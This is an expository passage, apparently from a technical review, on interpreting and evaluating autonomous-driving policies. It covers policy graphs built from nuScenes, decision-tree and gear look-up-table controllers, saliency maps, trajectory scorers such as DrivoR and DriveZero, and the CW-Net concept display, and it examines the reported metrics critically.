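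A language model can also score individual actions during training. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, tried this with two small models on a simulated highway. When one model drove the car directly, it avoided collisions in 94% of runs but averaged about 20.5 metres per second, close to the bottom of the scale, despite instructions to aim for 30 when safe. An ordinary reinforcement learning policy avoided collisions in 79% of runs at about 26.4 metres per second. Policies that learned from a mixture of the usual reward and the language model's scores fell between the two. The instructions put safety first, but the models were more cautious than instructed, and this bias carried over into the reward.

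Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, train a model to judge a planned path from a camera image. They show that a standard driving score can give high marks to a car that drives safely straight on at a fork where it should have turned off, so they add scores for following directions and obeying traffic rules. Their model judged collisions correctly in 80.6% of test cases. Its 97.6% for traffic rules measures agreement with another AI model, which supplied the labels, so it doesn't directly show how often the judgments are correct.

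Scores based on human ratings can have loopholes too. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a score that compares a planned path with human-rated paths only at three and five seconds ahead, so a planner could score well with an implausible path in between. The researchers added checkpoints at one, two and four seconds for training, but reported results with the standard score.

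**Testing a reward before using it.** *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the second check from one pair of drives to many. Its *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's. In a study with 11 participants, those who could see the coefficient picked rewards that led to better policies more often than those who couldn't. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), also uses it to learn rewards directly from people's preferences. For driving, the coefficient covers only the drives people rank, so if none of them includes a car driving around a stop line, a reward with that loophole can still get a perfect score.

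## Urban driving: a policy summarised as a graph or table

The tabular car in CARLA used a table of banded features to drive, so anyone could read its policy cell by cell. Most driving software takes in continuous values, such as a speed of 7.31 metres per second, so the exact same state may never recur. To summarise its policy in a readable form, an engineer has to sort the states into a manageable number of groups. A *policy graph* uses these groups to describe what the software did, without changing the software. A decision tree or look-up table can instead replace the software, so that the car follows the readable rules.

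### Turning recordings into a graph

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph built from 830 drives in nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. Each drive lasts about 20 seconds and is sampled twice per second, for a total of about 33,000 moments. The data include the car's motion, the people and objects around it, and a map. The method needs no access to the driver's software or reward, so it would work equally well on a human driver.

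Eleven features describe each moment. Five are yes-or-no features that record whether there is a crosswalk, a traffic light, a pedestrian, a two-wheeler with a rider or another relevant object ahead. The other six have several values each and cover the car's speed, steering, alignment with the lane, progress along it, the direction it will take at the next intersection, and any stop or yield area.

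The thesis behind the paper, *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Montese, 2024), gives the speed cut-offs. A car is "stopped" up to 0.2 metres per second, "low" up to 4.1, "medium" up to 8.3 and "high" above that. Cars at 4.2 and 8.2 metres per second therefore get the same label, although the faster one has almost four times the braking distance.

nuScenes has no labels for actions, so the researchers infer them from the motion. In the thesis, a deceleration of at least 0.3 metres per second squared counts as braking, even if the driver only lifted a foot off the accelerator. Combining pedal and steering labels gives ten actions.

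The software then counts how often each action and next description follow a given description. If 20 moments fit a description, and the car braked and came to a stop after 5 of them, the graph gets an edge labelled "brake" from that description to the description of a stopped car, with a probability of 5/20 = 0.25.

The eleven features allow 122,880 combinations, but few of them occur. The thesis compares six sets of features, whose graphs have between 562 and 2,442 states. The graph for the same eleven features has 2,153 states and 10,285 edges. On average, there are about 15 moments per state and three per edge, so many of the probabilities are based on only a few observations.

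### Asking what, how and why

The action frequencies for the current description are enough to answer the simplest question, what the car will do next. For longer-term questions, Montese and colleagues use a method from *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024). The user first guesses a goal, called a *desire*, and defines it as a set of descriptions plus a set of actions. If the goal is to let a pedestrian cross, the descriptions are those in which the car is moving near a crosswalk with a pedestrian ahead, and the actions are braking and stopping.

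The *intention* is the probability that the car will reach one of those descriptions and take one of those actions there:

I(s) = sum over all paths p from s of P(p) · P(desired action | last state of p)

P(p) is the product of the edge probabilities along path p, which ends the first time the car fulfils the desire. Suppose the car has a 60% chance of reaching the crosswalk description next and brakes there 90% of the time. If no other path fulfils the desire, the intention is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Montese and colleagues report an intention when this number is at least 0.5. The intention is a probability calculated from counts, and it doesn't show that the driver's software contains any such goal.

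The graph can then answer three questions:

- **What do you intend to do?** The software lists every desire whose intention reaches the threshold.
- **How will you do it?** It finds the path with the best intention values to the goal.
- **Why would you take this action?** It names the desires that the action makes more likely.

In one recorded scene, another vehicle cuts in without signalling while the car is changing lanes, and the car brakes almost to a halt. Shortly before, the software's answer to "what" is lane keeping, with an intention of 0.993. At the critical moment, the answer is a lane change to the right, with an intention of 0.589, and the answer to "how" is to accelerate while turning right, although the car actually brakes. The answer to why it would brake is that braking may help a lane change to the left, by raising that intention by 0.008.

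In the recording, the obvious reason is the other vehicle. The software could not give that reason because none of the listed desires covered avoiding a collision. Montese and colleagues propose adding such a desire, but an engineer who doesn't already know the reason for an action may not know which desire is missing.

The method also worked well in the same scene, where it helped the researchers find an error in the nuScenes map. The lane change started later in the graph than in the recording, and the researchers traced the discrepancy to a lane divider missing from the map.

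### One description for two situations

A slice of a heatmap holds the hidden variables fixed, whereas a policy graph averages over them. Suppose 100 recorded moments fit the description "low speed, crosswalk ahead, pedestrian ahead". In 40 of them the pedestrian is stepping into the car's path, and in 60 the pedestrian has already crossed and is walking away. Two cars might respond as follows:

| Situation | Moments | Car A brakes | Car B brakes |
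|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping into the path | 40 | 38 (95%) | 20 (50%) |
| Walking away | 60 | 6 (10%) | 24 (40%) |
| Merged description | 100 | 44 (44%) | 44 (44%) |

The 44% figure doesn't describe car A's behaviour in either situation. The graph also shows the same figure for both cars, even though car B fails to brake for half the pedestrians who step in front of it. More recordings would make the figure more precise but no more informative.

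In the thesis, the car slowed down in 32.7% of the moments when it approached a traffic light at medium or high speed. The nuScenes map doesn't record the lights' colour, so this figure combines red and green lights and can't show whether the car obeys them.

Montese also found that the "object ahead" feature was too broad. It included distant objects and parked cars, which made the car appear to ignore obstacles constantly. She then limited it to objects within 12 metres and excluded pedestrians, who have their own feature.

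Adding features separates such cases but leaves fewer observations for each. The thesis measures this trade-off using entropy, in bits. Going from 562 states to 2,442 reduced uncertainty about the next action from 1.54 to 1.33 bits, but raised uncertainty about the next state from 1.06 to 1.30. Even at 1.33 bits, predicting the action is as hard as guessing among about 2.5 equally likely options.

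### How far to trust the graph

Montese and colleagues report that they could attribute at least one intention to the car 75.7% of the time, which they treat as a measure of interpretability. They also report a 92.0% probability that the car then fulfils that intention, which they treat as a measure of reliability.

The 92.0% is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers calculate it from the graph's own probabilities and average only over states where the intention is at least 0.5, so it cannot fall below 50%. They also chose the features to score well on these measures.

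Most of the attributed intentions are for lane keeping, which is easy to fulfil. The car only has to be moving straight along its lane, with no turn planned, and then not turn for the next half-second. For turns, the thesis derives the "next intersection" feature from the direction the car later took in the recording, so the description already contains part of the answer.

The word "intention" can be misleading, as the results for stop signs show. The fulfilment rate is 83.6% for the intention to slow down or stop and 90.2% for the intention to ignore the sign. Both can be high because they cover several steps, so a car that coasts for half a second and then stops correctly counts as fulfilling both. According to the thesis, the car slowed or stopped in 45.2% of the moments when it was moving near a stop sign. If each step were independent and the car spent three steps near the sign, it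 would slow at least once with probability 1 − 0.548³ = 84% and fail to slow at least once with probability 1 − 0.452³ = 91%, close to the reported rates.

At night, the car never showed either intention, because it never drove near a mapped stop sign. If it had, it would have either slowed down or not, so at least one of the two intentions would have reached 0.5. The result therefore doesn't show how the car would behave at a mapped stop sign at night. Montese and colleagues suggest three possible causes: poor vision in the dark, wrong sign labels, or night drives in places without stop signs. Poor vision can't be the cause, because the stop-sign feature comes from the map.

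In a stricter test in her thesis, Montese built a graph from 518 dry daytime scenes and measured the probability it gave to the actions in other scenes. Assuming natural logarithms, her scores correspond to a typical probability of about 14% per action for 58 similar scenes and up to 18% for rainy ones. Guessing evenly among the ten actions would give 10%. A few unseen actions may account for much of this poor result, because the thesis suggests giving each one a probability of only 0.00001. Three or four of them in a 40-step scene would make up about half the score. The similar scores show only that the graph predicts about equally well in all conditions, not that it predicts well, although Montese concludes from them that it generalises to bad weather.

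A direct test of fidelity would be to use the graph to control the car and compare its driving with that of the original policy. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues cite earlier work that did this in a cooking game, where the policies derived from graphs behaved comparably to the originals. nuScenes doesn't allow this test because its traffic is recorded and can't react to a different driver.

### Decision trees trained to drive

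In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) trained decision trees as the policy itself. Each test in a tree compares one input with a threshold, and each endpoint, or *leaf*, holds a short formula for the acceleration or steering angle. A leaf might set the acceleration to 0.3 times the gap minus 0.5 times the speed.

Decision trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning because a small change to a threshold usually doesn't change any of the car's actions, which gives the algorithm no indication of which way to adjust the threshold. Paleja and colleagues solve this by having the tree make hard yes-or-no choices when the car acts, but calculating the adjustments as if those choices were gradual. This keeps the tree readable throughout training.

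They tested four simulated driving tasks: keeping to a curving lane, and smoothing traffic on a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring and a figure-eight road. The table shows the average total reward over five training runs. The directly trained trees have 16 leaves, with up to two inputs per formula:

| Task | Large network | Tree trained directly | Tree copied from the network | Soft tree simplified after training |
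|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 478.2 | 458.5 | 395.2 | −43,526 |
| Single-lane ring | 121.7 | 121.9 | 121.5 | 68.1 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,011.9 | 1,280.4 | 1,249.4 | 664.5 |
| Figure-eight | 1,104.3 | 1,088.6 | 1,113.8 | 322.9 |

The directly trained tree earned about 4% less reward than the network in lane keeping and roughly matched or beat it elsewhere, with at most 205 parameters instead of about 70,000 to 83,000. The paper's headline gain of 33% is over the average of three networks on the multi-lane ring, and the gain over the best of the three is about 3%.

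The copied trees also did well, and they had the highest average on the figure-eight road. They learned through DAgger, in which the tree drives, the network supplies its own action for each state the tree reaches, and the tree trains on those corrections. Trees that learned only from the network's own drives scored −359.0 in lane keeping. A likely reason is that a small error takes the car into a state the network never visited, for which the tree has no training example.

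The last column of the table shows that a summary can misrepresent the policy it simplifies. These trees began as "soft" trees, which blend all their inputs in every test, and in that form they scored 464.7 in lane keeping. The score collapsed when the researchers kept only the most heavily weighted input in each test. They found the error by letting the simplified tree drive. If an engineer had used it only to explain the soft tree, it would have looked like a plausible set of driving rules.

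All these scores are rewards, so they don't show how often the cars crashed. Paleja and colleagues also had not yet tested whether people understand the trees. On the ring roads, the inputs are the positions and speeds of 22 vehicles. A rule that sets the acceleration from one car's speed and another's position is easy to read, but it may still be hard to see why it works.

### A gear-shifting policy in 30 entries

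In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) used a look-up table to replace a network that picks the gear of an automatic transmission. They wanted a table because carmakers already use them and because ISO 26262, the standard for safety-related vehicle software, makes no provision for machine learning.

The network chooses a gear every half-second from the vehicle speed, engine speed and accelerator position. Its reward penalises fuel use and deviation from a prescribed speed. The researchers tried learning a table directly, but it needed too much data, and they would have had to choose the bands by hand. Instead they asked the trained network for its choice at 100 levels of each input, or a million states, and fitted a decision tree to the answers. The tree's thresholds became the boundaries of the table:

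entries = (N₁ + 1) × (N₂ + 1) × (N₃ + 1)

Here N₁, N₂ and N₃ are the numbers of thresholds for the three inputs. A tree three tests deep had two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the accelerator, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. This is the half of the table for an accelerator pressed no more than halfway, with identical rows merged:

| Engine speed (rpm) | Up to 20.45 km/h | 20.45 to 39.54 km/h | Above 39.54 km/h |
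|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,091 | gear 2 | gear 6 | gear 8 |
| 2,091 to 3,667 | gear 3 | gear 3 | gear 8 |
| Above 3,667 | gear 3 | gear 3 | gear 5 |

This table is a state-action heatmap written as numbers, and it is also the controller. The 5 in the corner stands out because the entries above it are all 8. In the simulation, the car shifted down to fifth gear at high speed under the table's control, while the network stayed in eighth. Laflamme and colleagues suggest that engineers could change the entry to 8 and test the result.

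They compared the table with the network and with an existing controller on a standard driving cycle. A fault means that the car strayed outside the permitted speed range for more than a second, and the test allows up to ten:

| Controller | Miles per gallon | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 46.50 | 8 |
| 30-entry table | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing controller | 38.76 | 8 |

The table kept only 27% of the network's fuel-efficiency gain over the existing controller, but it followed the prescribed speed better than both. It is also a favourable example, because the researchers picked the smallest tree that beat the existing controller and tested it on the cycle they had used to train the network. On other cycles, trees of this size generally had lower fuel economy and more variable results.

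Larger trees came closer to the network, and from a depth of about nine tests their fuel economy reliably matched the network's. But a tree six tests deep can contain 63 thresholds. If these are spread evenly over three inputs, the table has 22³ = 10,648 entries, too many to check by eye. At nine tests deep, the table could in the worst case have a million entries, as many as the states the researchers sampled.

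### Describing a driver or replacing it

A description can misstate the system because the two are separate. The policy graph can show "44%" while the car does something else in each situation, and the graph won't reveal the difference. Even the tree that PolicyExplainer fits, which matches the policy in at least 99% of states, may be wrong in the states where a mistake causes a crash. A table that replaces the network can't misstate the system in this way, because the car follows the table. The gear-5 entry is an error if the table is meant to describe the network, but once the table controls the transmission, the car will do what the entry specifies.

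The gear table shows exactly which gear the car will choose, but the choice may still be a bad one. Engineers still have to test how much fuel the car uses and whether it keeps up with traffic. A tree is easier to test exhaustively than a neural network. Paleja and colleagues point out that software can verify similar trees in time proportional to their size, whereas no known method is fast for all neural networks.

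Replacing a driving policy with a set of rules lowers performance, as with the gear table, and the rules become unreadable if the policy is too complex. Replacement also requires control over the vehicle's software, so a regulator or crash investigator who has only recordings can build a policy graph but can't replace the policy.

A replacement also needs inputs that a person can understand. The gear controller uses three measured quantities, and the ring-road trees get every car's exact position and speed from the simulator. On a real street, another network would have to extract this kind of information from sensor data. If that network misses a pedestrian, even a readable rule about braking for pedestrians will not apply.

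## Camera-based driving: image heatmaps and trajectory scores

A camera-based system takes in pixels, which make poor axes for a plot. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) presents DrivoR, a planner that uses four cameras with images of 672 × 1,148 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, its input is about 9.3 million numbers. A slice would show only what the car does when two pixels change brightness, but on a real road thousands of pixels change together when a pedestrian takes a step.

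An engineer could choose more useful axes, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance, but would then need a realistic image for every cell. Simulators can produce some of these images. HUGSIM, for example, rebuilds recorded streets as photorealistic 3D scenes and renders the camera views from wherever the car goes. Each heatmap would still cover only one street under one lighting condition, with everything else held fixed. Researchers therefore usually show which parts of an image influenced the system, or how it scores possible paths at one moment.

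### Colouring the image

An image heatmap, or *saliency map*, has the same shape as the camera image, and its colours show how strongly each region influenced one output. It describes a single situation, which would be one cell of a state-action heatmap.

The simplest way to make a heatmap is to alter the image and run the network again. For example, if the network steers 10 degrees left, and covering one patch of the image with grey reduces the angle to 4 degrees, the software gives that patch a colour representing a 6-degree change. It repeats this for every patch. *An XAI method for convolutional neural networks in self-driving cars* (Kim and Joe, 2022) uses a variant that compares values in the network's last hidden layer instead of its final output. Other methods calculate how fast the output would change with each pixel, which avoids running the network once per patch. An *attention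 map* shows the weights a network uses to combine information from different regions.

None of these maps shows what the car would do if the scene changed. Suppose a car brakes whenever at least one pedestrian is on the crosswalk, and two are there now. Covering either one leaves the other in view, so the car still brakes and neither patch gets any colour. A reader could wrongly conclude that the car ignores pedestrians. With only one pedestrian, her patch would be bright, but the map still wouldn't show whether the car would brake if she stood two metres to the left.

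A *counterfactual explanation* tests such a change directly by editing the scene. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reproduces an example in which removing a pedestrian changes the decision from "Stop" to "Go". This shows the effect of one edit, whereas a full heatmap would need an edited image for every cell.

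DrivoR's attention maps show how hard it is to infer a planner's behaviour from the inputs that influence it. In one scene, the part of the network that rates paths drew mainly on the back camera, although a traffic light was visible ahead. Kirby and colleagues suggest that training the network to predict compliance with traffic lights might shift its attention to the light. They also point out that DrivoR already scores very highly on obeying lights. That score is weak evidence that DrivoR uses the lights, because every planner in their comparison scored at least 98 out of 100. The attention map is also inconclusive, since a network may use information from a light without giving it much weight in the layer shown.

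Influence scores for measured inputs have a similar weakness. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe how Cui and colleagues used SHAP to compute such scores for a car-following policy with five inputs. The distance between the cars and their forward speeds had the most influence. The two sideways velocities had little, and Atakishiyev and colleagues conclude that the designers could remove them. However, these scores are averages over many states. If the car ahead moves sideways in 1% of states and this changes the policy's output by 0.5 each time, the average influence is 0.005. The input would look useless even though the policy uses it when that car changes lanes.

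### Explanations from a model that isn't driving

Atakishiyev and colleagues also tested explanations in words. They showed six driving clips, each 4 to 12 seconds long, to Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos. It correctly answered ordinary questions about three clips from real roads. It failed on all three simulated clips:

- When they asked about a red light in a scene with no traffic light, it accepted that there was one.
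- When they asked why a car was turning left, it answered that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic. The car was turning right.
- When a car drove through a red light, it explained that the light was turning green.

The researchers picked the clips and worded two of the questions to mislead the model, so three failures out of six is not an estimate of how often it usually fails. The third failure is the most serious, because the explanation would hide a dangerous fault from a passenger or a crash investigator.

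Video-LLaVA did not choose the cars' actions and had no access to whatever did. It can give a plausible reason for a turn, but nothing ties that reason to the calculation that produced the turn. Better answers would not change this. The remaining systems in this section start from numbers that the planner uses to choose the car's actions.

### How DrivoR proposes and scores paths

DrivoR compresses its four camera images into 64 short lists of numbers, 16 per camera. It uses these lists to generate 64 candidate paths, each a sequence of future positions and headings. During training, the software compares every path with the one a human driver took and corrects only the closest. The other paths can therefore differ from it, and the set can include both braking and overtaking.

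A separate part of the network then rates each path by predicting six sub-scores: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the correct direction, keeping a safe time to collision, making progress, and comfort. The correct values for training come from a scoring program that has access to the recorded scene, while the network predicts them from the camera images.

For the first version of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, DrivoR combines five of the sub-scores:

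score = collision × area × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

A path that is certain to cause a crash or leave the road scores zero, however fast or smooth it is. Three of the other sub-scores can compensate for one another. The sixth, for driving direction, has no effect in this version.

Suppose a lorry has stopped in the lane ahead, and the network predicts these values for three paths:

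| | Overtake | Wait behind | Mount the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 0.96 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Drivable area | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Time to collision | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Progress | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Comfort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Score, standard weights | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Score, cautious weights | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

With the standard weights, the car overtakes despite a predicted 4% chance of causing a collision. If the other values stayed the same, it would still overtake at any predicted chance up to about 12%. Knox and colleagues calculated this kind of break-even risk for driving rewards.

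The last row uses weights that Kirby and colleagues chose for the second version of NAVSIM, which also tests the car from shifted and rotated starting positions. These weights raise the collision sub-score to the tenth power and the drivable-area sub-score to the thirteenth. A collision value of 0.96 then counts as 0.66, the car waits, and the break-even risk falls to about 2%. (The example assumes perfect values for driving direction, which this version includes.)

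The engineer can make this change without retraining the network. In the researchers' tests, the cautious version did better on safety and comfort but made less progress. They tuned the weights on only seven scenes, some of which also appear in the final test. The benchmark's organisers had approved this.

Predicting the sub-scores separately also improved the driving. The network scored 90.0 out of 100 overall on a validation set when it predicted six sub-scores, and 88.2 when it predicted only the total. When one shared branch both generated and rated the paths, the score fell to 84.7.

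On the first NAVSIM test, DrivoR scored 93.7, or 94.6 with extra simulated training scenes, while human drivers scored 94.8. DrivoR's high score does not show that it can finish a drive, because the test evaluates a short path against a recording in which other road users do not react. In HUGSIM, where the car's earlier actions affect the situations it faces later, DrivoR completed 81% of the route in easy scenarios but only 50% on average. That was still the highest average of the four planners tested there, even though DrivoR had no training on HUGSIM.

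### A heatmap over actions in one state

An engineer can draw the 64 paths on an overhead view and colour each by its score to make a heatmap over actions in one state. This is like one row of the Q-value table for the crosswalk, with 64 paths instead of brake, hold and accelerate. The heatmap shows the rejected paths and the margin between the two best, and separate plots can show each sub-score.

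Unlike Q-values, however, the scores cover only the few seconds of the proposed path and ignore what follows. In the crosswalk problem, if scoring stopped with the car one cell from the pedestrian at speed 2, the path would get a full score for avoiding a collision even though a crash was already certain. The time-to-collision sub-score partly corrects for this.

DrivoR also generates new paths at every moment, so the columns of this one-row table keep changing. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) presents a planner that scores a fixed set of paths instead, so an engineer could follow the score of one hard-braking path through a whole drive and see when it starts to rise.

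Similar scorers are now common. *Vault* (2026) uses DrivoR's scorer, and *PlanWAM* (2026) also rates 64 paths with six sub-scores. *SWIFT* (2026) applies the same NAVSIM formula to predicted probabilities and calls the result a "ranking surrogate". The term is fair because multiplying the probabilities treats the failures as independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one misjudged kerb causes both a collision and a departure from the road. The two sub-scores are then 0.9 each and their product is 0.81, although the path has a 90% chance of avoiding both failures.

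Each sub-score can also be wrong. If the network misses a cyclist, a path through the cyclist may get a high collision sub-score and be drawn in the colour of a safe path. Choosing the best of many paths makes such errors more likely to matter, as with noisy Q-values. Suppose 20 of the 64 paths would cause a crash, and the scorer has an independent 2% chance of mistaking each one for safe. The chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%.

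DrivoR's best version scored 99.1 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions on the first NAVSIM test, so roughly one scene in a hundred ended in such a collision. To find the cause, an engineer could rate all 64 paths for each of those scenes with the benchmark's own scoring program. The error is in the learned scorer if any of the paths is safe, and in how the network generates paths if none is.

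### DriveZero: searching by estimated value

*DriveZero*, from the carmaker Xiaomi, came closer to a heatmap of Q-values. It trained a teacher policy, DriveRL, by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic based on recorded scenes. The teacher received the exact positions of other road users, the map and the state of the traffic lights. A second, camera-only planner then learned to copy the teacher's paths.

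The teacher's action consists of two numbers, which set how quickly the acceleration and the steering angle change. It normally takes the action its policy rates as most likely. In search mode, it also draws up to 63 alternatives from the policy's probabilities and simulates each one for five steps, with the policy choosing every action after the first. It scores each first action as follows:

S = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵V

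The five rewards come from the simulation, and γ is 0.99. V is the return that a second network, the *critic*, predicts from the state reached after the fifth step. If the simulated car crashes, S includes the penalty and all later terms are zero. S therefore estimates the Q-value of the first action.

The car switches to the best alternative only if that action's score is at least 0.03 higher than the usual action's. Suppose the usual action earns 0.009 per step and leads to a state worth 0.50. Its score is 0.044 + 0.476 = 0.520. An alternative that earns 0.008 per step and leads to a state worth 0.55 scores 0.039 + 0.523 = 0.562, so the car switches. If the critic had valued that state at 0.53, the alternative would have scored 0.543 and the car would have kept its usual action. The car can earn at most 1/110 per step, apart from a bonus for reaching the goal, so the required margin equals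 about 3.3 steps of perfect driving.

Because the action has only two dimensions, an engineer could plot these scores on a grid, with change in acceleration on one axis and change in steering on the other. The points would cluster around actions to which the policy gives high probability, so the plot would show little about unlikely actions. In the example, more than 90% of each score comes from the critic, so the colours would mostly show a learned estimate rather than the simulated second of driving.

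The researchers tested the search on nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded driving scenarios with scores from 0 to 100 that combine safety, progress, rule-following and comfort. With 64 candidates, the search raised the average score over six settings from 93.01 to 93.57. Scores rose by an average of 0.99 points in the three settings where other vehicles replay their recorded movements, but by 0.12 in the three where vehicles react to the car. One possible reason is that the search predicts other vehicles' movements by extending their current motion, without accounting for reactions to the car. Real drivers do react, so the smaller gain is probably closer to what the search would add on a road.

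Instead of this search, the camera-only planner generates 64 paths and ranks them by six predicted sub-scores, as DrivoR does. With extra simulated training data, it scored 95.3 on the first NAVSIM test, above the human drivers' 94.8. Its higher score came from making more progress (92.5 against 87.5), but it did slightly worse than the human drivers at avoiding at-fault collisions (99.2 against 100).

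### Named concepts in a test car

Engineers at the robotaxi company Motional and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put explanations on a real car's dashboard. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) describes the car's planner, which learned from 80 hours of expert driving to rate 146 candidate paths by how closely each resembles human driving. The planner's input is a list of detected objects instead of raw images, so the explanations cover the planning and not the object detection.

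The researchers replaced the last layer of the planner with two parts and called the result CW-Net. The first part gives each path a value for each of eight or ten named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second part uses only those values to rate the path. They trained CW-Net to match human-readable scenario labels and to choose the same paths as the original planner. In simulation, its driving results differed from the original's by less than 1%.

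Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the rating depends only on the concept values. This rules out the problem with Video-LLaVA, whose answers had no connection to the driving. But the values may not measure the concepts they are named after. On data held back from training, the concepts had an average precision of 23%, so when CW-Net reported a typical concept, it was wrong about three times out of four. De Santis, a researcher interviewed by MIT News about other concept-based models, warns that a model "might secretly use concepts we are unaware of". A value labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" could also carry information about something else that makes the car stop.

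The display also omits how much each concept affected the path's rating. Reward components simply add up, but CW-Net combines the concepts in a small neural network, and a reading of 80% does not show whether the concept raised or lowered the rating.

The researchers tested the display on three surprising events on a private track. In the first, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone. The safety driver blamed the zone, but the display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on, the car set off. In the version they used for this test, the concepts run alongside the planner and do not affect its choice, so the claim of causal faithfulness does not apply.

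In the second event, the car stopped beside a traffic cone while the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle". The team removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place with a similar reading. This result showed that the driver's explanation was wrong. It is weaker evidence for the display's explanation, because there was no stopped vehicle to remove. A direct test would set the value of the "approaching stopped vehicle" concept to zero and check whether the planner picks a different path.

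The third event matters most for safety. The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began the tests at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the planner wasn't set up to receive cyclists as input and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate emergency system had braked each time. A reward trace or a crash count would have recorded only safe stops. Tomov (2026) explains in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the fault was in an older experimental planner with known gaps.

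Kenny and colleagues then showed recordings of these events to nine Motional employees and 30 members of the public. After seeing the concepts, 35 of the 39 moved towards the correct explanation or became more confident in it. The study had no control group, and the display had already proved helpful in all three events.

In a larger study, the team showed 99 people 12 clips from drives it had recorded in Las Vegas. About half of them saw the concepts, while the control group saw speed and steering data. In surprising situations, the concepts helped people identify what the car was responding to, understand why it acted and predict what it would do. The gain was largest for identifying what the car was responding to (1.29 standard deviations) and smallest for prediction (0.61).

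In ordinary situations, people who saw the concepts scored about half a standard deviation lower on understanding why the car acted. With groups of this size, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, but it is not significant after correcting for six comparisons. The researchers reported no significant differences in these situations and concluded that the concepts did no harm. Because most driving is ordinary, the possible harm deserves a larger study.

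A person was also driving in the Las Vegas clips, with CW-Net running in the background. The researchers selected moments when the human's driving resembled the planner's behaviour on the track. The study therefore shows that people can learn from the display, but not that it explained a self-driving car's decisions in city traffic. Participants answered after each clip ended, whereas a safety driver has to read the percentages and react while the car is moving. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) notes that researchers have yet to show that people gain this insight early enough to intervene reliably.
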